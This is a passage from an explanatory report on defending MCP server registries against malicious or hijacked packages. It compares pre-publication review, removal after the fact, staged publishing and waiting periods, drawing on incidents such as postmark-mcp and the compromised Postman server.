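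Staged publishing would probably have stopped GHAPPIER if the maintainer had required it, because a person with the second factor would have had to approve a release they hadn't made. Delaying installation by even one hour would also have been enough. Lists of known malware would not have helped, because neither OSV nor GitHub had an advisory for the release when CloudSEK published on 20 September, eleven days after the attack. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

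### Review before publication or removal afterwards

The argument for reviewing servers in advance is that removal comes too late for the first people who install one. Postman and npm took hours to remove the infected packages, and postmark-mcp stayed up for about a week after it turned malicious. Malware can steal a key in seconds, and deleting the package does not undo the theft. Warnings can take even longer. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that eight malicious packages passed 40,000 combined downloads while advisories missed some of the packages.

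Reviewers can also check packages that users won't. Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer, usually without anyone looking at the package or its maintainer. Bloom sells security products, but it is plausible that users rarely check what their agents install, and one careful reviewer could protect thousands of people. A reviewer could also ask why an account unconnected with Postmark was publishing a package with Postmark's name.

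Stacklok's ToolHive registry of MCP servers combines automated checks with manual review, accepts only servers with certain open-source licences, and labels each one as verified or experimental. It also requires a minimum level of popularity, which excludes many new imitation servers but also legitimate new ones. Popularity is also a weak sign of safety.

The main difficulty is updates. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp were clean, and both Postman's server and dforge-mcp were legitimate until somebody else gained access. All three would have passed a single review at the start. Reviewing every release is far more work. As an illustration, if each of the 21,643 servers that Kraishan counted in the official registry released one update a month, and each update took half an hour to read, it would take about 68 full-time reviewers. The MCP Registry describes itself as a community project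 with limited capacity for moderation.

Review also delays security fixes. Anthropic's fix for the Inspector and the fix for mcp-remote would have waited in the same queue as everything else, while people kept running versions with critical flaws. Reviewers might well have approved both programs in the first place.

Supporters of open publishing can also point out that MCP grew through the work of volunteers. They write most servers, and many would not go through an approval process for a small tool. Whoever ran that process would also decide which companies and hobbyists could reach users. When the registry launched, the project chose to keep the central list open and let each marketplace or company apply its own standards (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A bank can then require a full review without delaying publication for everyone else.

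That arrangement depends on the marketplaces doing the checks. The MCP Registry relies on npm and the marketplaces, but npm mostly checks accounts and looks for known kinds of malware. A user who copies an npx line from a web page never visits a marketplace.

A waiting period is probably the best compromise for releases from established publishers. It leaves publishing open, gives scanners and researchers time to examine a new version, and can exempt security fixes. A three-day wait would have been enough to block the malicious versions of Postman's server and dforge-mcp, which lasted less than a day. Waiting is less reliable for a new package that uses a company's name, as postmark-mcp showed. Having a person check whether the company knows about such a package would help more, and it takes far less time than reading the code of every update.
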